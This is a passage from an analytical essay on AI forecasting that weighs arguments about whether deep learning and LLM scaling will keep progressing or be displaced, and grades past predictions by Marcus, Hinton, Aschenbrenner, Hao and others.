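Aschenbrenner has a better example in MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. GPT-3 solved about 5% of them when the test appeared in 2021. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the test, said that simply using larger budgets and models would be impractical if trends continued, and that progress would probably require new algorithms. Professional forecasters, who had no rival method to defend, also expected slow progress. Within a year the best model solved 50%, above the upper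 end of their forecasts, and by 2024 the figure was over 90%.

Yet scale only partly explains the jump. Google's Minerva, the model that reached 50%, was very large, but it had also been trained further on mathematical text, wrote out its working, and chose its answers by majority vote over many attempts. Aschenbrenner calls some such gains "unhobbling" and counts them separately from computation. The forecasters were badly wrong about how fast scores would rise, but the test's makers were partly right that size would not be enough.

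Amodei says something similar about his own list. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that each time, either researchers found a way around the obstacle or scaling overcame it. He also defines scaling broadly. He told Patel that his 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", named seven things that matter: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two points about keeping the calculation numerically stable. Reinforcement learning counts as more scaling under this definition, but as an added technique under the terms Marcus set in 2022.

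An advocate can accept all this and still say "never bet against deep learning", because the slogan covers better training methods as well as bigger networks, and the difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to bet. This reply is strong, but it implies that the doubters underrated a large field's ability to solve its problems. A critic who says that LLMs need new components is not underrating that ability.

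### Whether present doubts come from the same source

The fourth premise fits some present doubters well. One example is the claim that statistical models can learn syntax but not semantics, which Amodei associates with the linguist Noam Chomsky. It comes from a school of thought that was already skeptical of neural networks in the 1980s. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2024 Nobel Prize interview, Hinton says the school is wrong to deny that LLMs understand language, because neural networks now process language far better than anything the school produced.

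Other doubters were on the winning side of the neural network revival. AlexNet vindicated LeCun's digit-reading network, yet he is the first name in Aschenbrenner's note on refuted skeptics. Sutton, whose essay Amodei treats as a statement of his own hypothesis, has become a critic of LLMs. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel.

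Sutskever helped build AlexNet, and Aschenbrenner dedicated his essay to him. In November 2025 he told Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research, and that scaling up another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. It is hard to accuse any of the three of prejudice against neural networks, and Sutton and Sutskever can hardly have overlooked scale.

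An advocate's best answer is that being right once does not make someone right again. LeCun was right that networks should learn their own features, but he was wrong about GPT-5000 if, as Aschenbrenner says, GPT-4 easily handled that kind of physical reasoning a year later. This answer also weakens the argument for discounting present doubters. If LeCun is no more credible now for having been right in the 1990s, other experts should not lose much credibility because their predecessors were wrong.

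Present claims of a wall also often come with better reasons than the old complaint about convexity. The worry about data, for example, rests on an estimate of how much text exists. Amodei puts the internet at hundreds of trillions of words, many of them repetitive or worthless, and he told Fridman that a shortage of data was "definitely possible", though he would bet against it. He answered the worry without citing past errors. He said models can generate their own training data, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did when it learned to play Go better than any human by playing only against itself.

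Amodei also took Sutton's objection seriously. Models train on trillions of words, far more than any person encounters in a lifetime. Amodei called this "a genuine puzzle" but thought it probably did not matter. He suggested that training a model from random weights does part of what evolution did for the human brain. These arguments are about data and learning, and their strength does not depend on whether earlier doubters were wrong.

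### How much weight to take off

The argument supports a weak conclusion, that expert doubt alone settles little, much better than a strong one. The first two premises are nearly enough for the weak conclusion. Able people turned away from a method that later succeeded, so a funder who hears that most experts expect scaling to stall should ask for their reasons. Branwen usefully suggests asking doubters what specific task, and what specific number, would change their minds. Whatever happened in the 1990s, a skeptic who can answer deserves more attention than one who cannot, and the same is true of experts who are confident that scaling will work.

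The strong conclusion is that no wall is coming. Amodei admitted to Fridman that "we have nothing but inductive inference" to show that the next two years will be like the last ten. The same record can also support the opposite inference. Patel pointed out that people had not been talking about continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as an employee does, a couple of years earlier. They noticed the gap only when models had passed many other tests and were still less useful than expected. Patel suggested that once researchers fill it, they may find something else is missing.

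Amodei replied by bringing up the barriers that had dissolved. He added, "Some of them are real", and named the need for data as one and continual learning as perhaps another. Both men were describing the same series of obstacles, but Amodei drew confidence from those that had been overcome, while Patel was struck that another had always followed.

Advocates who go beyond the weak conclusion rely mostly on a different argument, that present trends will continue. When Amodei first saw scaling work in 2019, he gave it a 50% chance of success and claimed only that this was much more likely than anyone thought. By February 2026 he was 90% confident that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His evidence was the models' progress in coding and their steady improvement with more reinforcement learning. Aschenbrenner extrapolated growth in computation and efficiency,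 and expected the two together to multiply "effective compute" by about 100,000 in four years.

For both of them, the fact that past doubters were wrong helps to answer people who distrust such extrapolations, but it doesn't show how long a curve will continue. Branwen, for all his scorn for the critics, left that open in 2020, when he wondered whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity", a sigmoid being an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off.

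## The argument that today's dominant approach will be displaced in turn

Skeptics of scaling can point to the experts who trusted support vector machines (SVMs) before 2012, just as advocates point to the experts who doubted neural networks. SVMs still led the ImageNet contest in 2011, a year before AlexNet won it. Skeptics argue that if a leading method can be displaced that quickly, LLMs may not lead for long either.

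### Who argues from history

Timothy Lee made a mild version of this argument in Understanding AI in 2024. He reminded readers that conventional wisdom can be wrong, which he called "the opposite lesson" to the one the leading companies had drawn from AlexNet. He expected perhaps another generation or two of impressive results from scaling, and saw "at least a chance" that it would stall within a few years. If it did, he argued, the field would need stubborn people who noticed and tried something else.

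A reader of Lee's article suggested instead that the conventional wisdom had been right. Neural networks, huge image collections and graphics chips each looked unpromising alone, and they did not work until somebody combined them. A successor to LLMs might likewise consist of parts that do not work well today.

Brooks (2026) makes the most sweeping version of the argument in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, an essay about the history of technology in general. His example is steam. From 1712 steam engines pumped water out of coal mines. Fifty-seven years later a separate condenser made them far more efficient, and they began to drive factories. By about 1838 steamships could cross an ocean with enough cargo to make a profit, and the turbine of 1884 brought electricity generation. Then, around 1900, new uses stopped appearing. Petrol engines beat steam in cars, and steam was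 unsuitable for aeroplanes and rockets.

Brooks thinks the same may happen to neural networks and reinforcement learning. Progress may come to depend on other ways of learning, or on something other than machine learning. His evidence is that "all past technologies have eventually been supplanted by new ones". He does not say when this will happen or how far the present methods can go before then, because he thinks nobody knows. He says researchers should work on successors now, since new technologies take decades to become practical.

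Three other well-known researchers criticized the field's direction in the autumn of 2025, and they used history in different ways. Llion Jones, one of the eight inventors of the transformer, took his example from 2017. As VentureBeat reported, he recalled researchers endlessly adjusting recurrent networks for small gains until the transformer made all that work seem irrelevant. He feared that people were again "just concentrating on one architecture and just permuting it". (According to NVIDIA, Noam Shazeer, another of the inventors, has compared recurrent networks to steam.)

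Jones's example supports a fairly small change, since transformers are themselves a form of deep learning. The alternative his company has promoted, the "continuous thought machine", is also a neural network, with brain-like synchronization added. Jones also does not think transformers are finished. At an investors' event in March 2026, described in MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), he denied being "anti-Transformer" and said that coding agents were still making major advances.

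Sutton applied his own bitter lesson to LLMs. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as general methods overtook hand-built knowledge before. Patel asked why developers could not start with an LLM and add learning from experience. Sutton answered that this is possible in principle, but "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad", because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

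Sutton's best example is Go. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and was stronger. But Go has clear rules, a definite winner and as much practice as a computer can generate, and few jobs offer all three. The comparison between LLMs and hand-built knowledge is also loose, because an LLM picks up knowledge through a general learning method that improves with more data and computation, whereas a chess expert had to write each rule into a program. Sutton called it an interesting question whether LLMs are a case of the bitter lesson. He also said the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now puts LLMs at roughly a quarter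 of intelligence.

Sutskever used history instead to argue that a new idea can be shown to work on modest hardware. He told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that the years from 2012 to 2020 had also been an age of research. AlexNet needed only two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He expects the current approach to run out before it produces a system that learns as people do, but he bases this on how much worse today's models generalize than people, not on the fate of earlier methods. He also has great confidence in deep learning itself. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, though something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

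### LeCun's case against LLMs

LeCun is the best-known critic of LLMs among the people who revived neural networks, and his case is mostly technical. He lists three limitations of LLMs in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

The first concerns prediction. An LLM learns to predict its input in full detail. This works for text because there is a finite number of words and the model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the details in a frame are unpredictable anyway. LeCun wants a system to predict only what is predictable, as the gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

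His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains an encoder, which turns the input into an abstract summary, together with a predictor, which predicts how that summary will change. The main difficulty is "collapse", in which the encoder gives the same summary for every input. Predictions are then perfectly accurate but useless, so the training method has to prevent this.

The second limitation is the lack of a world model that a system can use for planning. In symbols, the model predicts the next state of the world from the present state s and a possible action a:

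s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

A program with a good f can try out many sequences of actions without performing them and choose one that leads to its goal. LeCun says a pure LLM does no such search, because it only writes one word after another. He acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he considers this a primitive kind of search and no longer counts such systems as pure LLMs.

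LeCun's third point is about cost. Developers pay experts to write sample answers, but the possible questions are endless, so a model that seems brilliant can fail on an unusual version of a simple question. The problem is smaller where a computer can check the answers. LeCun gives programs and mathematical proofs as examples, two areas where LLMs have done especially well.

LeCun is blunter in public. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and reports his claim that almost no AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. The university writes that he sees LLMs as "essentially a dead end" on the way to human-level AI. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he argued at a Paris conference in July that a child learns more about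 the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

The first objection is strong for video and robotics, but it does not show that systems trained mainly on text will stop improving at work done through text. Agents can also do a lot without the kind of planning he describes. MUIP reports that Jones asked one to handle a Swedish translation for his father. It had trouble accessing an online service, found a free alternative, worked through numerous error messages and finished in 20 minutes. Trial and error of this sort is practical on a computer, where most mistakes are easy to undo, but not for a robot carrying a pan of hot oil.

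When LeCun does bring up history, he uses it to stress how hard AI is. He told the audience at Brown that human-level intelligence was almost certainly harder to achieve than people think, because for 70 years it had always proved harder than expected. The warning is fair, but it applies to his own world models as much as to LLMs.

### The argument in four steps

Brooks, Jones and Sutton rely on different episodes, but their reasoning has a common form:

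1. Rivals overturned the dominant approaches of the past.
2. The supporters of those approaches did not see it coming.
3. Today's dominant approach resembles them in the ways that matter.
4. Rivals will therefore overturn today's approach too.

Philosophers have debated a similar argument about scientific theories for decades. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, attacked the idea that a theory's success is a good sign of its truth. He listed theories that had succeeded in their day but later proved false, such as the phlogiston theory of burning, the caloric theory of heat (which treated heat as a fluid) and the optical ether, a substance supposed to carry light. According to the resulting argument, called the pessimistic induction, today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false too, because so many past ones have.

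Defenders of science have two standard replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. One is that the induction is a fallacy. Peter Lewis argued this in 2001, in "Why the Pessimistic Induction Is a Fallacy", by comparing the induction to a common mistake about medical tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 early theories are true, that every true theory is successful, and that 5% of false ones are successful by luck. Then there are 20 true successes and 49 false ones, so most successful theories are false. If scientists get better at proposing theories and 500 of the next 1,000 are true, there will be 500 true successes and only 25 false ones, even though success is as good a test as before.

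In the same way, AI researchers may have replaced one approach after another because most of the early ones were poor. If so, we could infer little from that record about how long a good one will last. But the reply does not establish whether the field has found a good one yet.

The other reply is that successive theories have a lot in common. Physicists gave up the ether but kept the equations for light that believers in it had worked out. This reply is even stronger in engineering, where people can reuse whole components, as the inventors of the transformer reused attention.

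In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford pointed out that scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of. Yet they have repeatedly failed to think of the theory their successors would adopt, even though the evidence of the time supported it equally well. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Applied to AI, it means that the lack of any known alternative better than LLMs is weak evidence that none exists.

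In 2011 Ludwig Fahrbach answered both Laudan and Stanford by pointing to the enormous growth of science. He argued that most scientific work in history is recent, and that the best theories have not changed during that time. An advocate of deep learning could argue similarly, because far more people have worked on AI since 2012 than in all the years before. But much of that work tested only variations on the leading approach, which is what Jones complains about, and the leading architecture for language did change in 2017.

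Technologies differ from theories in that they can be displaced by something better without anyone discovering a flaw in them. Caloric theorists were mistaken about heat, but engineers who chose an SVM in 2005 may have had the best tool available, and SVMs still do what they did then. It is therefore easier to expect that a technology will be displaced than that a well-supported theory will be refuted, but displacement is also less of a criticism of the people who use the technology now.

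### How well the premises hold up

Brooks's statement about past technologies is almost true by definition, because a technology that still leads its field does not count as past. A fair survey would include old approaches that nobody has replaced. Nearly all computers have used silicon transistors since the 1960s, even as the number on a chip has grown from a handful to billions. Backpropagation has been the standard way to train neural networks for forty years, and it has outlasted the recurrent networks that researchers once used it to train.

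Steam turbines still produce electricity from coal, gas and nuclear fission, and Brooks expects them to do the same for fusion. But around 1900, steam stopped being the main source of new kinds of machine. If LLMs followed the same course, they would still do an enormous amount of work, but another technology would be used for new tasks.

The events of 2012 are an odd example of a new approach replacing an old one, because neural networks date from the 1950s and the SVMs they replaced date from 1992. Neural networks were not an unconceived alternative either. Lee heard a lecture about them in 2008, and Fei-Fei Li recalls in a memoir quoted by Understanding AI that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Those colleagues knew about neural networks but misjudged them. The transformer fits Stanford's argument better, because nobody had designed one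 in 2010.

If the revival is a guide, the successor to LLMs may already exist and be out of fashion. Sutton and LeCun both propose candidates with long histories. Sutton reminded Patel that agents that learn from experience already exist, and LeCun had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before prediction worked so well for text. But long neglect doesn't show that an approach will succeed, since most of the neural network designs that researchers neglected in the 1990s never came back.

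Li's memory and Sutton's admission to Patel that the success of neural networks with language surprised him both support the claim that people did not see the change coming. But LeCun recalls that many researchers suspected recurrent networks "would not go very far", so some insiders did expect that change, or remember expecting it. And if experts cannot foresee such changes, neither can skeptics. The experts' poor record is a good reason not to feel sure that LLMs are safe from displacement, but it does not help anyone predict what will replace them or when.

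Brooks gives little support for the third premise, that today's approach resembles its predecessors. His reasoning would apply equally to world models if they took over, so it does not show a weakness in neural networks. Jones gave more specific reasons at the MUIP event. He said that a 16-year-old learns to drive with perhaps a millionth of the data a self-driving car needs, and that a person who learned in California can drive in Paris, while a car trained in California cannot. These would be reasons to look for a better method even if no approach in AI had ever been displaced.

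Even if all the premises are true, they don't establish when the present approach will be displaced or limit what it can do before then. An engineer who predicted in 1769 that something would eventually replace steam would have been right, but the replacement was about 130 years away, and by then steam had driven factories, trains and ocean liners. Someone who refused to invest in steam because of that forecast would have missed most of the industrial revolution.

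### How soon a successor might come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that AGI may arrive soon even if it needs a new paradigm. He disputes the common inference from "LLMs will not be enough" to "human-level AI is far away".

He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance as big as deep learning in about sixteen years. He gives a one-in-four chance that the first will arrive within three years, and the same chance that the second will arrive within five.

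Alexander states no formula, but a standard one produces his numbers. Suppose that an approach has led for t years, and that today is equally likely to fall at any point in its total period of dominance. The share of the period that has already passed is then a random number between 0 and 1. For the approach to last more than s further years, that share has to be less than t/(t + s). The probability of this is

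P(lasts more than s further years) = t/(t + s)

Setting t/(t + s) equal to 1/2 gives s = t, so the median wait is the approach's present age. For the 25th percentile, the chance of lasting longer must be 3/4, which gives s = t/3. That is three years if t = 9 and a little over five if t = 16.

The distribution has a very long tail. The wait has a one-in-four chance of being longer than 3t, which is 27 years for the transformer, and the average wait is infinite. This is why Alexander warns against halving the median to find the 25th percentile.

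The result depends heavily on which starting date one chooses, and people can defend several.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | One-in-four chance within | Even chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 4.7 years | 14 years | 42% |
| Backpropagation becomes widely known, 1986 | 40 years | 13 years | 40 years | 20% |
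| Perceptron, 1958 | 68 years | 23 years | 68 years | 13% |

The first row is about a change as large as the move to transformers, and the last is about the end of neural networks altogether, so someone who asks only how soon "the current paradigm" will end can get either 3 years or 23 from the same rule. The episode makes the last two dates especially hard to justify, because neural networks existed throughout the 1990s and 2000s but did not dominate machine learning. The time since 1958 is therefore not a measure of how long they have been dominant. Counting from their return in 2012 avoids this problem.

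Alexander's own list of landmarks would allow an even later start. Models that reason before they answer appeared in 2024, and with that start, another advance of that size would have a one-in-four chance of arriving within eight months. Recent advances may look like landmarks mainly because they are recent. If so, people will tend to choose late starting dates and therefore estimate short waits.

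The formula also assumes that nothing else is known about the approach. Anyone who knows of a shortage of training text or a promising rival should adjust the estimate. The assumption that today is an ordinary moment is doubtful too, because people ask how long a technology will last when it has just taken over or seems to be in trouble, and both are unusual times.

The rule, applied to SVMs in 2011, nineteen years after their invention, gives a 5% chance that they would lose their place within a year, which they did in computer vision. This does not refute the rule, since one case in twenty should turn out this way, but it shows that the rule can give little warning of a displacement.

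Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries are gone. He answers that fields also attract more researchers, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that the field of AI is growing unusually fast and will soon have AIs to help, so he thinks the wait will be shorter than Lindy's Law predicts.

If advances arrive at a constant average rate, however, a different formula applies, and the time since the last one makes no difference. If we date neural networks to 1958, his list has six landmarks in 66 years, or one every 13 years on average. The chance of another within s years is then 1 − e^(−s/13), which reaches one in four after just under four years. This is close to his answer for the transformer, but the calculation counts the arrival of chatbots as an advance equal to deep learning.

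Alexander's formulas estimate when the next large advance will come, but that advance may not be the one AGI needs. LeCun says that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" are necessary, and several take longer to arrive than one. Alexander is still right on his main point, that the need for a new paradigm does not imply a long delay without some further reason to think the paradigm is far off.

Some critics do not expect a long delay either. Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. But according to Brown University, LeCun said that within five years people might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path.

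### Whether progress would resume where LLMs stopped

Alexander also argues that while LLMs keep improving with scale, the leading companies have no need of a new paradigm and will not risk pursuing one. If scaling stops producing gains, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress will continue from where it left off. On this view, forecasters should extend the present trend whether or not LLMs can reach AGI.

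There is some support for this, since the hardware would already be in place. Alexander notes that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but says that companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to do again. Sutskever's examples also support it. If a few dozen GPUs were enough to show what a transformer could do, a large company could test many candidates at once.

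The neural network revival does not suggest that such a change would bring only a few months of confusion, though. After LeCun and his co-authors described LeNet-5, it took fourteen years for the same basic design, with enough chips and labelled images, to win over vision researchers.

A new method may need something other than chips, which today's companies have plenty of. Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed want agents to learn from real experience. They told Sequoia Capital that synthetic data is "a big mistake" and that the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, their agents would have to gather much of their experience in real time, and buying more GPUs would not speed that up much.

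Alexander's two claims about companies are also hard to reconcile. If companies avoid new paradigms for as long as LLMs improve, they will turn to proposals that nobody has tested at scale when that improvement stops. Brooks would expect these proposals to need decades of work, as steam power did before the condenser. Sutskever told Patel that there were now more companies than ideas.

Whether Alexander's claim is plausible also depends on the kind of successor. A better architecture for predicting text could train on the same data and chips as today's models and might match them within months, so the claim is plausible in that case. A system that used an LLM as one component would have the LLM's abilities from the start. A network that learned from video or its own experience, with no LLM inside it, would have to learn to write code and prove theorems some other way before it could take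 over where LLMs had stopped.

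## How forecasts built on the episode have fared

People on both sides have attached dates to their forecasts, and some of those dates have passed. The oldest forecasts are from 1995, when neural networks were losing ground and nobody knew whether they would recover. Most of the later forecasters could cite the revival as an example.

### Two bets at Bell Labs

Larry Jackel headed the Bell Labs department where researchers developed both convolutional networks and SVMs "within a few meters of each other", as LeCun put it in KDnuggets' *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (2014). In 1995 Jackel made two bets with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of SVMs.

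Hinton gave the terms of two bets between Jackel and Vapnik in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with conditions and bounds, of why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, and added that he would still win if he worked out the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

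Vapnik won the first bet, and the theory is arguably still missing. A bound limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on the ones it trained on. In one standard version, someone assigns a prior probability P(h) to every possible setting h of the model's weights before seeing any data. If the n training examples are a random sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting satisfies

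error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A setting of the weights that takes b bits to write down can have a prior probability of 2^(−b), so a long description gives a loose bound. AlexNet had 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images. At 32 bits per weight, the bound on the gap between its error on the training images and on new images is about 23.5, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points would require describing the trained network in about 35,000 bits, or four kilobytes.

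In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorized them. A theory based only on how much a network can fit therefore could not explain why the same networks did well on new pictures when trained with real labels. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post, this result "shattered the feeling of optimism" among theorists. Another 2026 post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, describes a full theory as "far from established".

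Andrew Gordon Wilson disagrees. According to a summary of his paper *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different*, he thinks long-standing bounds, including ones like the formula above, already explain the puzzle. A large network can fit almost anything, but it tends toward simple solutions, which have short descriptions. Even if Wilson is right, nobody had shown this for large networks by 2000.

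Jackel won the second bet, in which Vapnik had wagered that nobody would choose neural networks. Banks were still reading checks with them, and Hinton mentions credit card fraud detection as another common use. Simard and his colleagues set their digit-reading record in 2003. In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber writes that a group of neural networks also won a NIPS contest in 2003, although they had only two hidden layers. He also writes that SVMs and other methods dominated many practical applications around 2000, so Vapnik was right about what most people would prefer.

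Hinton thought Jackel and Vapnik were both wrong, because the real obstacle was practical. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, the slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues for his course, describes the computers of the 1990s as thousands of times too slow and the labelled datasets as hundreds of times too small. (AlexNet's training set was about 130 times the size of LeCun's collection of zip code digits.) Hinton already knew the outcome when he made this judgment. But the bets do show that both men assumed understanding and use would go together. Jackel expected people to understand large networks and keep using them, and Vapnik expected them to do neither, but people ended up using them more than ever without understanding them.

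Three years after AlexNet, Vapnik was still criticizing deep learning as ad hoc, according to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015). The article replies that when data is plentiful, researchers can test methods even if nobody can guarantee from first principles that they will work.

### A new technique every decade

The best-known forecast based on the field's changes of fashion appeared in MIT Technology Review in January 2019. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) tracked the frequency of certain words in the abstracts of every paper in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an online archive, up to November 2018.

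Hao concluded that every decade had "essentially seen the reign of a different technique". Neural networks led in the late 1950s and the 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, SVMs in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different. Hao took this to mean that the era of deep learning "may soon come to an end".

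The magazine may have been more confident at first. In the subtitle quoted in beSpacific's *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, the era "is coming to an end", but in a copy printed in 2022 it "may come to an end".

The paper count gives this forecast very little support. The archive's AI section goes back only to 1993, as Hao acknowledges, so it contains no papers from the first three decades on the list. For the 1990s and 2000s, she describes "steady competition" among neural networks, Bayesian networks, SVMs and other methods, which is hard to reconcile with one technique dominating each decade. The pattern comes from a broader account of the field's history, and citing 16,625 papers makes it look more like a measured result than it is.

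Almost seven years into the 2020s, all the leading AI systems are deep neural networks. The forecast said only "may" and gave no date, so it cannot strictly fail, and the decade has three years left. But anyone who acted on it in 2019 would have left the field just before its greatest successes. Domingos's claim is more accurate if "technique" means something narrower than deep learning, since LLMs built on transformers have dominated the 2020s but did not dominate the 2010s.

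The count also showed that a rapidly growing share of papers were on reinforcement learning, which Hao linked to the success of DeepMind's Go program. Developers later used reinforcement learning to teach LLMs to reason. A reader who extrapolated this trend and ignored the conclusion would have anticipated an important development, though it added to deep learning rather than replacing it.

### A plateau in 2020

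In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (December 2020), Tsimenidis went further than Hao and argued that progress was already slowing, writing that what had looked like an exponential curve "starts to resemble a sigmoid". His evidence was that self-driving cars had come no nearer to full autonomy in cities, game-playing programs were still only playing games, and companies were shutting down disappointing chatbots.

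The timing was poor, because OpenAI had announced GPT-3 that summer and over the following years the field improved faster than it ever had. Tsimenidis judged progress by the products on sale, which can lag well behind research.

He also listed things that deep networks supposedly could not do, and these claims can be checked individually. Some were out of date when he made them. He wrote that networks give every word of a sentence equal weight, six years after researchers had introduced attention. He also wrote that backpropagation needs labelled data, but GPT-3 had already learned from ordinary text, in which the next word serves as the label.

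Other claims were reasonable in 2020 but have since failed. One was that the sentence "John is father to Mary" is meaningless to a neural network, and that it cannot recognize that "George is father to John" describes the same relation. Today's chatbots handle such sentences easily. Another was that people must map any "uncharted territory" before a model can learn anything there.

Two of Tsimenidis's complaints have held up better. He pointed out that people can learn from a single example while networks need enormous amounts of data, a difference Amodei still called a puzzle in 2026. He also objected that nobody can say in human terms how a large network reaches its decisions, which remains largely true. Neither problem stopped progress, so he was wrong about what would follow from these weaknesses.

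### Marcus's wall

Marcus made his best-known claim about the limits of deep learning in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. His history of the field resembled Hao's. He wrote that AI had "flitted from fad to fad", from expert systems to Bayesian networks to SVMs, and that deep learning had been the favourite since 2012.

Marcus's claim was more cautious than his title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He said that models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on measures of toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He argued that the scaling laws OpenAI had found were only observations and might stop holding, much as Moore's law for computer chips had arguably slowed after decades.

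Gary Marcus also gave examples of deep learning's limits. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The model continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. In a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry 3 to 1.

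The essay failed as a forecast that deep learning was about to stall. Reasoning, one of the four weak points Marcus named, is now a strength of the leading models. But this improvement did not come from size alone. BIG-bench, a 442-author paper he cited that June, concluded that further progress "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone". Training models with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer was a new approach, at least compared with GPT-3.

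Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling "wouldn't get us to AGI". Events have not refuted that claim, which is much more modest than saying deep learning as a whole is hitting a wall. Most readers in 2022 probably took the title literally, and it misled those who did about the next four years.

### The bets between Marcus and Alexander

Three months after the essay, Marcus estimated a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift to reach AGI, compared with Alexander's 60%. He also estimated an 80% chance that symbol manipulation will be a necessary component, compared with Alexander's 34%. He accepted bets on both points.

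Neither man thought the methods of 2022 were likely to be enough. Even Alexander, who was defending scaling in this exchange, considered a paradigm shift more likely than not. Their agreement on this limits what the first bet can show, because how strongly an outcome favours one man over the other depends on the ratio of the probabilities they gave it.

| Outcome | Marcus | Alexander | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
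| AGI needs a paradigm shift | 90% | 60% | Marcus, by 1.5 to 1 |
| AGI needs no paradigm shift | 10% | 40% | Alexander, by 4 to 1 |
| AGI needs symbol manipulation | 80% | 34% | Marcus, by 2.4 to 1 |
| AGI needs no symbol manipulation | 20% | 66% | Alexander, by 3.3 to 1 |

If a paradigm shift turns out to be necessary, Marcus will deserve only slightly more credit than Alexander. The bet on symbols is a better test, because their estimates were on opposite sides of 50%.

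Both bets are still open because they depend on what AGI turns out to require, and people may never agree on who won. The shift has already happened according to Alexander's 2026 list of paradigms, which includes the reasoning models of 2024, but it probably has not by the stricter standard he used in 2022.

Marcus also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, but Musk did not reply. The deadline would have made the forecast easier to test, though the bet would still have needed a definition of AGI.

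### Forecasts by advocates of deep learning

Advocates of deep learning have also made forecasts that failed, and one of the clearest was Hinton's. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should "stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus noted in Nautilus that machines had not replaced a single radiologist by the end of that period, and that the prevailing view by then was that the task was harder than it looked. Hinton had been right about neural networks for decades when most experts were wrong, but that did not make him reliable at predicting when deep learning would master a specific job.

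Aschenbrenner's forecasts of June 2024 are the most detailed and so the easiest to grade. He expected the computation used to train the leading models to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and more efficient methods to contribute about the same again. He also predicted how much companies would spend and earn, and how large their training clusters would be.

| Forecast | Outcome |
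|---|---|
| Training computation grows about 3.2-fold a year | Roughly right up to mid-2025, with xAI's Grok 3 above the trend and models from OpenAI and Anthropic below it |
| Investment in AI computing doubles every year, to about $300 billion in 2025 | Close: four large companies planned to spend about $320 billion that year, though not all of it on AI |
| The largest training cluster reaches about 300,000 top-end chips by mid-2025 | Behind: the largest known clusters training a single model had 100,000 to 150,000 |
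| A leading company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Behind: the highest figure in March 2026 was about $60 billion |
| Models with openly available weights fall far behind | Wrong: the best ones, from China, trail by some months |

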